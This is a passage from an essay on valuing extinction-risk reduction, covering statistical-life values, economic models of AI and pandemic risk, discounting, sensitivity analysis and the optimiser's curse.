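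The table understates the value of asteroid and pandemic work because it credits each project only with preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill give a 10 km asteroid a 1% chance of killing everyone. If it would kill half of humanity in the other 99% of cases, and a warning would save a twentieth of those people, the Spaceguard Survey cost about $500,000 per death averted instead of $25 million. Smaller catastrophes generally matter more on this view, because the fact that humanity would recover is no reason to dismiss them.

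### Which people count

Lewis's estimate suits the strictest person-affecting view, on which only people who exist now matter. On that view, spending the same $1 billion ten years later protects fewer of the people who count, because some have died and children born since then are not counted. Work on dangers that are small now but will grow later is also worth less.

Other person-affecting views count everyone who will exist whatever we do. On these views, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it kills, and extinction means billions of deaths whenever it happens, but the generations that would have followed still count for nothing. But small changes in people's daily lives alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive will be someone who would have existed whatever we did. To keep these views workable, their defenders have to count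 the size of the population instead of particular people.

Some people think creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. On this asymmetric view, future people affect the calculation only through their suffering, and if that suffering is great enough, extinction could be an improvement.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for $1,000 more in annual pay, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected extra death. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million. American agencies mostly infer this value from wages, while European ones tend to ask people what they would pay for more safety.

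The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million per statistical life, up from $9.1 million in 2012. That is about 2,600 times the cost of saving a life with bednets, so many projects that are far less cost-effective than bednets still pass a government's cost-benefit test. Lewis's project would avert about 330 expected American deaths per $1 billion, or one for every $3 million, so it would pass even if the United States ignored everyone else.

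A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk that everyone in the United States dies saves an expected 330,000 of its 330 million people. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $3.3 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, base a policy on this kind of calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%), they get a 17% risk over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

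They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of Americans, that reduction saves over 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the government's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, of which about 80% goes to Americans who are already alive. With their preferred inputs (a 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

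These benefits depend on the cut in risk of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley support only by appealing to plausibility. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. A cut of 0.1 points is a relative cut of 5.4%. If the package achieved only the 1% relative cut that other authors assume, its benefit would be about $360 billion, and it would fail the test even at today's $14.2 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

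The package also favours biological defences, which would get about $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. AI would get $10 billion, although it accounts for more than half of the risk they assume. They have a separate, firmer argument for the biological spending. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics of that size happen about once a century, so this would be a one-fifth cut in a risk that researchers can observe.

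Shulman and Thornley also argue that people who care about the far future should ask governments for no more than this, because voters would reject extreme sacrifices for future generations and the cheapest ways to reduce extinction risk would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway. The main exception is refuges, which would save few present people but might let humanity recover. For these they would add what citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds, which at $5 per American comes to $1.65 billion a year. Surveys suggest that such concern can grow. The share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about the long term.

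### Posner's calculation

Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes two decades earlier. His four cases were asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism (Parson 2007, *The Big One*). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which Mises Daily quoted as an absurdity. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive. But in a talk that Reason covered, he put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life and $300 trillion for suffering. By these figures, the attack would cost more than human extinction.

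The dollar value placed on extinction can change whether reducing the risk is worth the cost. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the yearly cost of protection must be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the total loss. If extinction would cost $600 trillion, Lewis's cut of 10⁻⁶ is worth $600 million a year, less than the $1 billion it costs. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $14.2 million, the same cut is worth about $114 billion a year.

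### Why the price may not fit large or shared risks

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from choices about tiny risks. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, stress that it can't be used to infer much about what people would pay to avoid a large chance of death, which they expect to be much more. Applied to a whole population, it also gives a total that no country could pay. At $14.2 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about 167 years of the country's output. For a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, the implied payment is $14,200 per person, or a sixth of a year's output. The country could pay that, but it is far outside the range of choices from which economists derived the value.

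Shared risks raise a separate problem, because a worker who takes a dangerous job expects his family and country to outlive him, and extinction would end them too. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh said that the tools of economics work best for marginal changes and risks that markets can price. He still wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis because it forces people to consider the scale of the loss.

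### Economists' models of catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck treat death as a very large drop in consumption, rather than multiplying a price per life by a population. They choose the size of the drop to match the value of a statistical life, which they take to be seven times a person's lifetime consumption. The result depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. At a risk aversion of 2, dying is as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption. A disaster that kills 5% of people, as the 1918 influenza did in some countries, is then as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26%.

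They next ask what share of its consumption society would permanently give up to eliminate a threat. Their "mega-virus" has a 2% chance of arriving each year and kills 5% of people on average. Society would give up 27% of its consumption to avert it at a risk aversion of 2, and 10% at a risk aversion of 4. Averting nuclear terrorism, which they treat as a purely economic disaster, is worth 15% at the lower risk aversion. Averting both is worth 36%, less than the 42% sum, because a society that has paid to remove one threat has less left to spend on the other. Evaluating each catastrophe separately therefore overstates what a country should spend on all of them.

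These figures assume that the population grows by 2% a year, which cancels out the 2% discount on future welfare. With no population growth, the figures for the mega-virus are 15% and 8%. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), a later version of the paper, puts the figure for major pandemics at 10% or more.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies similar methods to AI. He asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and also considers a case where AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

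| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies taking only a small risk of extinction. That limit does not apply to the gains from living longer.

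Giving future people more weight has opposite effects on the acceptable risk in the two cases. When AI brings unlimited consumption but no health benefit, lowering the discount rate to slightly below zero reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. The 91% figure is based on the assumptions that the gain lasts forever and that taking the gamble now is the only way to get it. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower may be better.

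Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given. As a comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of COVID-19, which carried a death risk of about 0.3%. His model has four main assumptions:

- There is a 1% risk of extinction, which strikes once, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
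- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the starting risk reduces the best level of spending to 8.3%. Keeping the starting risk at 1% but adding one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

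In his model, spending isn't worthwhile if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the removable risk as a share of a year's income. In the main case these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. At a starting risk of 0.1%, it is 0.3. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, so the model justifies no spending if their forecast is right. It justifies a great deal if the risk is 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave in one survey.

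The third assumption is far more pessimistic than those in other estimates. On Jones's curve, the first $1 billion of American spending cuts the risk by about 0.001% of its initial level, roughly 800 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assumed. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about the first billion, a country could remove much of the risk cheaply and spend well under 15.8%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner acting for everyone would pay heavily to reduce the risk, even if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve a life. If no spending could remove the risk completely, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all, and only unlimited gains from wealth could change that.

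### Discounting

US agencies discount future benefits at 2% to 7% a year, partly because money can earn a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. At 7%, a benefit ten years away loses about half its value. Discounting lives at these rates reduces even an endless future to a modest total. If 100 million people are born every year forever, the discounted number of future lives is 100 million divided by the discount rate.

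| Yearly discount rate | Discounted future lives |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4 billion |
| 3% | 3.3 billion |
| 1% | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 billion |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, all future people together count for less than half as much as those alive today. Most philosophers who write about extinction reject discounting lives merely because they come later, but accept discounting for the chance that those lives never happen. A constant extinction risk has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate. A risk of 20% per century is equivalent to 0.22% a year, which gives about 45 billion expected future lives, close to the four centuries' worth in the simple model.

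Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare this risk with the ordinary risk of dying. If *M* is the yearly chance of extinction and *m* is a person's yearly chance of dying from other causes, a selfish person multiplies next year's welfare by

*(1 − M) × (1 − m)*

and has no reason to distinguish the two dangers. Someone who cares equally about descendants multiplies it by 1 − *M* alone, provided that births replace deaths, because the children will be there to benefit. Having children is no protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk will become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

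That follows for investments that do not affect the risk, such as a railway. It is doubtful for prevention, because a higher risk also leaves more to prevent. Suppose a project would remove a tenth of the extinction risk in a single year, 50 years from now. At a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting that long, and the project averts about 1.4 million deaths in expectation among the 8 billion people then alive. At 2% a year, that chance is only 36%, but the project averts 5.8 million deaths in expectation. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure would lower the risk, which covers any prevention worth funding.

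Their conclusion resembles the simple model's result that a cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. But that result comes from adding up all future generations, since a higher risk in every century leaves fewer of them to save. If only present people count, a one-point cut saves 80 million lives whatever the starting risk, and a 10% relative cut is worth more as the risk rises. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. High estimates of extinction risk therefore strengthen the case for reducing the risk for people who ignore the future, even where they weaken that case for people who count all of it.

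### Average views

On an average view, only the average welfare of everyone who ever lives matters. If we count only humans, making the future larger soon makes almost no difference. Suppose 120 billion past people had an average welfare of 1 and future people will have 2. A future of a trillion lives raises the overall average to 1.89, and a future of 10¹⁶ lives raises it to almost exactly 2.

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas have shown that this changes when there are a great many other lives that our choices don't affect. If *Z* such lives have an average welfare of *z*, then adding a much smaller number *N* of lives with welfare *w* changes the overall average by about

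*N × (w − z) ÷ Z*

The change in the average is proportional to *N*, as on the total view, except that a new life counts as a gain only if it is better than the average of the unaffected ones. Suppose there are 10²⁰ unaffected lives with an average welfare of zero. Then 10¹⁶ future lives change the average 10¹⁶ times as much as one extra life of the same quality, the same ratio as on the total view.

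Wild animals are the obvious candidates for these unaffected lives, since most of those that will ever live may already be dead. One commenter on Lewis's estimate put the number alive today between 10¹³ and 10²². If animals count and their lives are on average barely worth living, or worse, an average view strongly favours preventing extinction. This holds only if the unaffected lives outnumber the future ones. That may be true with 10¹⁶ future lives, but a galaxy with 10⁴⁵ digital minds would outnumber all the animals that ever lived, and most of those minds would then add almost nothing to the average.

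## Which inputs control the answer

Estimates of the cost of saving a life by preventing extinction range from 20 cents to millions of dollars. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result of a calculation depends on each input. Readers can use it to find which disagreements about the inputs would change a decision.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, hold the others fixed and record how far the result moves. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the most influential input at the top. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of how one branch of investment research uses these methods, changing one input at a time is the most common kind of sensitivity analysis, and most people outside the specialty use the term only for this method.

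Changing one input at a time can make an estimate look more robust than it is. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% extinction risk, so if there are 10¹⁴ future lives, each life costs $1 to save. If humanity instead faces a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, it lasts five centuries on average, with 5 × 10¹⁰ future lives, and the cost rises to $2,000 per life. If there are still 10¹⁴ future lives but the $1 billion removes only 1/800 as much risk, as on Charles Jones's curve, the cost is $800. Either cost is below the $5,500 it takes to save a life with bednets, but if both changes are right, each life costs $1.6 million.

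*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, by Andrea Saltelli and a colleague, uses geometry to show how many combinations of inputs an analyst misses by varying one input at a time. The possible values of each input form one side of a cube that has as many dimensions as there are inputs. The analyst starts at the centre and moves in one direction at a time, so every point she checks lies inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, are always outside the ball. With two inputs, the ball is a circle inside a square and covers 79% of it. With four inputs it covers 31% of the cube, and with ten it covers 0.25%.

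In the AI example, the effects of the two changes multiply. In other models the inputs interact, so the effect of changing one depends on another. In Muñoz Morán's twenty combinations of risk and growth, switching from constant risk to a time of perils multiplies the value of an action by 18 if value is constant. Switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplies it by about 680 if risk is constant. Multiplying these effects would give a factor of about 12,000, but making both changes together multiplies the value of an action by 110 million.

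### Why logarithms suit this calculation

The simple estimate is a product:

*lives saved per dollar = future lives × risk × relative cut ÷ cost*

Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

*log(lives saved per dollar) = log(future lives) + log(risk) + log(relative cut) − log(cost)*

On a base-10 log scale, a tenfold error in any input moves the result by one unit, so an input's influence depends only on how many orders of magnitude its plausible values span.

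Linear scales work badly for such wide ranges. Suppose an analyst believes that the number of future lives is between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ and has a computer pick random numbers evenly across that range. About 99% of the picks will be above 10²², and about one in a million will be below 10¹⁸. If the computer picks the exponent evenly between 14 and 24 instead, every order of magnitude is equally likely.

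Logarithms can't represent zero or negative numbers, however. An analyst who thinks a project might increase the risk, or that the future might be bad on balance, has to calculate those cases separately and subtract the harm.

### Ranking the inputs

The table gives the range of published figures for each input and how many orders of magnitude the result can change across that range.

| Input | Low figure | High figure | Orders of magnitude |
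|---|---|---|---|
| Lives per century | 10⁹ (Bostrom, Earth only) | 10³⁴ (Newberry, Milky Way with digital minds) | 25 |
| Centuries that humanity lasts | 5 (constant 20% risk) | 10¹¹ (Newberry, Milky Way) | 10 |
| Risk from pandemics this century | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research) | 3% (Ord) | 4.3 |
| Discount rate on future lives | 0% a year | 5% a year (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | 4 |
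| Relative cut in risk from $1 billion | 0.001% (Jones) | 1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 2.9 |
| Risk from AI this century | 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10% (Ord) | 2 |
| Years that the cut lasts | 1 | 50 (Muñoz Morán) | 1.7 |
| Quality of the future, compared with the best feasible | 1% | 50% (MacAskill and Trammell) | 1.7, or a change of sign |
| Risk from all causes this century | 1% (superforecasters) | 19% (2008 conference) | 1.3 |
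| Cost of saving a life with bednets | $4,000 | $5,500 | 0.1 |

Some rows overlap, so the last column can't simply be added up. For example, a discount rate and a constant risk both reduce the expected value of the future. But the first two rows, which together make up the number of future lives, vary far more than the rest. Even the more modest range, from Geruso and Spears's 30 billion future births to Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, covers 13.5 orders of magnitude, more than the next three rows combined.

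This ranking applies when a funder compares extinction work with bednets. If she compares two extinction projects, the number of future lives multiplies both and cancels out, so the size of the risk and the proportion by which each project reduces it matter most. Greaves and MacAskill's AI project is 5,500 times as cost-effective as their pandemic project whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10²⁴. The number of future lives also cancels out of the comparison with bednets if each death today removes an equal share of all later generations.

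### Varying all the inputs together

Statisticians distinguish local methods, which study the calculation around one set of inputs, from global methods, which cover the inputs' whole range. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain that global methods generally require the analyst to give every input a probability distribution first. A computer can then draw a random value for each input, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. Muñoz Morán lists this technique, Monte Carlo simulation, among the follow-up work his study still needs.

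The next step is to divide the variance of the results, a measure of how widely they spread, among the inputs. An input's Sobol' index is the share of the variance that it explains by itself. Its total index also includes every interaction it takes part in. If the total index is much higher than the Sobol' index, the input's effect depends heavily on the other inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim tested the method on a model of how materials respond to strain. One of its ten inputs explained about 70% of the variance by itself, and two others explained none.

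For a product of independent inputs, each input's share of the variance is easy to calculate by hand on a log scale, where the inputs don't interact. If every exponent in a range is equally likely, the share is proportional to the square of the range's width in orders of magnitude. Suppose a funder spends $1 billion on preventing pandemics. The risk lies between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 2%, as in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, and the relative cut in that risk lies between Jones's 0.001% and the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill chose for AI. Here are the results for three ranges of the number of future lives.

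| Range of future lives | Variance from future lives | Variance from risk | Variance from relative cut | Combinations that beat bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ | 33% | 45% | 22% | 45% |
| 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ | 39% | 41% | 20% | 97% |
| 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ | 80% | 13% | 7% | 99% |

The number of future lives dominates only in the last row, where the analyst allows for large-scale space settlement. In the other two, the pandemic risk matters slightly more. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) compared several global methods on three computer simulations and found that they mostly ranked the inputs similarly, but that the choice of ranges was particularly critical. An analyst can therefore make almost any input look decisive by giving it a wide enough range, and should justify each range as carefully as a best guess.

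The last column also changes most between the first two rows, where the low end of the range rises from 30 billion to 10¹⁴. How often extinction work beats bednets depends mainly on the low end of the range, while its average advantage depends on the high end.

Multiplying best guesses hides all of this. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same problem in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. Best guesses for these factors suggest that the galaxy should have many civilisations, yet we see none. But the evidence allows some factors to vary by many orders of magnitude, and when Sandberg and colleagues included that uncertainty, an empty galaxy was no longer surprising. Estimates of future lives similarly have an enormous average, even though there is a good chance that the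 number will be small.

### Changing the model

Economists compare formulas using elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1%. An elasticity of −2 means that a 1% rise in the input lowers the result by about 2%.

Thorstad's formulas give the value of a relative cut in risk as *fv* if value per century is constant, *fv/r* if it grows linearly and *fv(2 − r)/r²* if it grows quadratically, where *r* is the risk per century. Halving *r* leaves the value of the cut unchanged in the first case, doubles it in the second and roughly quadruples it in the third. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut when the risk is 20% per century and when it is half that. In the last two rows, the risk falls to 0.01% per century after the time of perils.

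| Model | Value at r = 20% | Value at r = 10% | Elasticity at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0 |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 1*v* | −1 |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 19*v* | −2.1 |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 541*v* | −3.2 |
| Constant value, two centuries of perils | 160*v* | 90*v* | +0.75 |
| Constant value, ten centuries of perils | 27*v* | 39*v* | −1.25 |

Halving the risk changes the value by a factor of nine at most, while changing the model and keeping the risk at 20% changes it by a factor of up to 1,600. The model also determines the direction of the effect of halving the risk, as the last two rows show. The choice of model still matters more over a wider range of risks. Under quadratic growth, lowering the risk from 19% to 1% multiplies the value of the cut by about 400, but at a 1% risk, replacing constant value with quadratic growth multiplies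 it by 20,000.

Discounting is similar. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their pandemic estimates with discount rates of 1% and 5% a year. On the highest survey figure, a life-year costs 12.5 cents with no discounting, $770 at 1% and $1,300 at 5%. Going from no discounting to 1% raises the cost about 6,000 times, while going from 1% to 5% less than doubles it.

People who disagree about which model to use may have no data that could settle the disagreement. A commenter on an online version of Thorstad's argument thought quadratic growth was an odd assumption, because a civilisation that wanted resources would expand extremely fast and then have nowhere left to go. He preferred logistic growth, which has a cap. In Muñoz Morán's figures for constant risk, replacing quadratic growth with logistic growth multiplies the value of an action by 7,200. A better estimate of this century's risk would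 not show which growth model is right.

### How many future lives each project needs

When an input is this uncertain, an analyst can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. The break-even number of future lives is

*lives that $100 of bednets saves ÷ absolute cut in extinction risk that $100 buys*

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that bednets save a life for $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* now lists $5,500 per life, or 0.018 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill did not calculate the break-even populations below, but these follow from their figures for each project.

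| Project | Cut in risk per $100 | Break-even future lives, bednets at $4,000 | Break-even future lives, bednets at $5,500 | Equivalent constant risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining large asteroids | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Pandemics | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.01% |
| Spaceguard Survey | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 0.03% |
| AI | 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 55% |

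The last column gives the current break-even as a level of risk. Assuming ten billion people live in each century, extinction work beats bednets only if the risk stays below that level.

The search for the remaining asteroids fails this test on Earth. Ord puts the risk from natural hazards alone at one in 10,000 per century, which is hundreds of times too high for the search to pass with ten billion lives per century. It would pass only with far more lives per century. This ignores the people whom a warning would save from an impact that did not cause extinction. The pandemic project passes only if the total risk from all causes is about as low as Ord's figure for natural hazards. The AI project passes even with Geruso and Spears's 30 billion future births. But if $1 billion removes 800 times less risk, the AI project needs 1.5 × 10¹³ future lives, or a constant risk below about 0.07% per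 century.

The higher price of bednets lowers all these thresholds by only 27%. Further research on that price could hardly change the comparison.

### Which average to use

An analyst with several estimates of one input has to combine them. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, and the median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean is the average of their logarithms, converted back into an ordinary number. These three results are almost the same when the estimates are close together, but they are far apart for estimates of pandemic risk.

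The 2008 survey's figures for natural and engineered pandemics are for separate dangers, so they should be added, which gives 2.05%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treated them as the ends of a range. They did the same with their figures for wars and for terrorist attacks, which should also be added and come to 0.019%. Their estimate for laboratory research is a range, with a geometric mean of 0.0011%. The table combines these three figures in different ways. The costs assume 10¹⁴ future lives and the $250 billion programme that cuts the risk by 1%.

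| Average | All three methods | Cost per life | Without the survey | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 145 | $36 | 1 in 9,900 | $2,500 |
| Median | 1 in 5,300 | $1,300 | 1 in 9,900 | $2,500 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 2,800 | $710 | 1 in 22,000 | $5,500 |

The bottom-right figures match Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Leaving out the survey and using the geometric mean raised their cost per life 150-fold, from $36 to $5,500. They explain that the arithmetic mean is effectively determined by the highest estimate, and that using it would have favoured extinction work.

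Their choice is cautious, but it does not give an expected value. If each method has a one-in-three chance of being right, the probability of extinction is the arithmetic mean of the three estimates, even though the survey supplies 99% of it. An analyst who distrusts the survey should give it less weight. If she gives it 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two methods, the risk is about one in 3,300 and saving a life costs $820. So anyone who gives the survey even 1% weight should arrive at a cost much lower than $5,500.

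Averaging costs instead of benefits causes a separate error. Suppose a project is equally likely to save lives at $1,000 each or at $100,000 each. The average cost per life is $50,500. But $100,000 would save 100 lives in the first case and one in the second, an average of 50.5 lives, or about $1,980 per life. Funders with a fixed budget need the $1,980 figure. Gregory Lewis's mean of $9,200 per life-year in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* is an average of costs. He found that replacing one type of probability distribution with another could change that mean by a factor of about two.

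### Inputs that move together

Thorstad's objection to multiplying an average risk by an average future applies to the AI estimate too, because riskier worlds don't last as long. The error comes from this link between the inputs. If they were independent, multiplying their averages would be exact however uncertain each one was, so Thorstad goes too far when he adds that it is exact only if the product never varies.

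Suppose two worlds are equally likely, each with ten billion lives per century, and $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI in either.

| | AI risk this century | Later risk per century | Future lives | Lives saved by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 10% | 20% | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Safe world | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Average | 5.05% | – | 5 × 10¹³ | 5.3 × 10⁸ |

The correct answer is the average of the last column, about 530 million lives. Multiplying the average risk by the average number of future lives and by 1% gives 25 billion, which is 48 times too high.

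High risk this century could also go with a long future, perhaps because the technology that makes this century dangerous would make later ones safe. If the 10% AI risk goes with the long future and the 0.1% risk with the short one, $1 billion saves 50 billion lives on average, twice the 25 billion that multiplying the separate averages gives. With two equally likely worlds, multiplying averages can understate the benefit by at most a factor of two, but can overstate it by any factor.

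Linked inputs also complicate the ranking, because Sobol' indices assume that inputs are independent. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, when inputs are linked. To calculate an input's share, the analyst measures how much more variance she can explain by adding it to each possible subset of the other inputs, then averages the results. Linked inputs then share the credit for what they explain together. For a calculation with only four or five inputs, it is simpler to write out a handful of complete scenarios, as in the table above, and give each a probability.

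### What to ask for beside a headline figure

GiveWell's page on its large grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a good example of how to present an estimate. It gives a range beside the best guess, so readers can see that the low end, 5.4 times the benchmark, is just below the 6 times that GiveWell normally requires. The page also lists ways the estimate could be wrong, such as other funders spending less on malaria because GiveWell is spending more.

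Estimates of extinction work rest on much weaker evidence than bednet trials, so a reader should ask for more:

- a low and a high figure for each input, with a note on whether it comes from measurement or judgement
- the break-even value of the least certain input
- the result under at least one other model of how risk and value change over time
- the result when several inputs are unfavourable at once
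- the type of average, and whether it is an average of lives saved or of costs
- the scenarios that link the inputs, if the analyst did not treat them as independent
- the probability that the project does harm, and how much

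## Estimation error and how to correct for it

A range for each input shows how wrong an estimate could be, but not whether it is more likely to be too high or too low. Funders compare many projects and pay for the one that looks best, which favours projects whose value has been overestimated.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a funder compares three projects, each of which would save 100 lives. She doesn't know this, and each of her estimates is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. But all three are low only one time in eight, so the highest averages 137.5. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, it will save 37.5 fewer lives on average than she expected. If her estimates are twice as noisy, and are equally likely to be 0 or 200, the highest averages 175 and the average shortfall doubles to 75.

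Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their results for options of equal value whose errors follow a normal curve. About two-thirds of such errors are smaller than one standard deviation, a measure of their spread. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of ten is too high by 1.54.

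Errors in extinction estimates multiply, so orders of magnitude are a sensible unit for measuring them. If ten projects are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the best-looking project typically appears about 35 times as good as it is. If the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, it appears about 40,000 times as good as it is.

The curse also applies when the options differ in value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which is zero on average.

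The overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly the best. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the 0.54 figure to correct the original paper, which had given 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.

An error that raises or lowers every estimate by the same factor can't make one option look better than another. An error in the number of future lives works this way when a funder compares extinction projects with each other. But the estimate for bednets usually leaves out future lives, so the same error fully affects a comparison between extinction work and bednets.

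The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimiser expects too much from her decisions but isn't necessarily making bad ones. Bad decisions follow when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose trials show that a charity will save 100 lives, while a speculative project would really save 60 but has an estimate equally likely to be 0 or 120. A funder who goes by the higher estimate will pick the speculative project half the time, and save 40 fewer lives whenever she does.

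### Pulling estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst would have believed about the project before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this idea to charity in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to people who multiply rough guesses and give to whichever charity scores highest, including those who argued that charities working to reduce extinction risk must be best because the stakes are so large.

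His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people trust the second score more. He describes a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

A cost-effectiveness estimate has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a formula worked out by Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. If the prior and the error both follow normal curves, the adjusted value lies between the prior and the estimate, and

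*weight on the estimate = σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + σₑ²)*

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior, which describes how much projects really differ, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the error. The same formula works on a log scale, with both measured in orders of magnitude.

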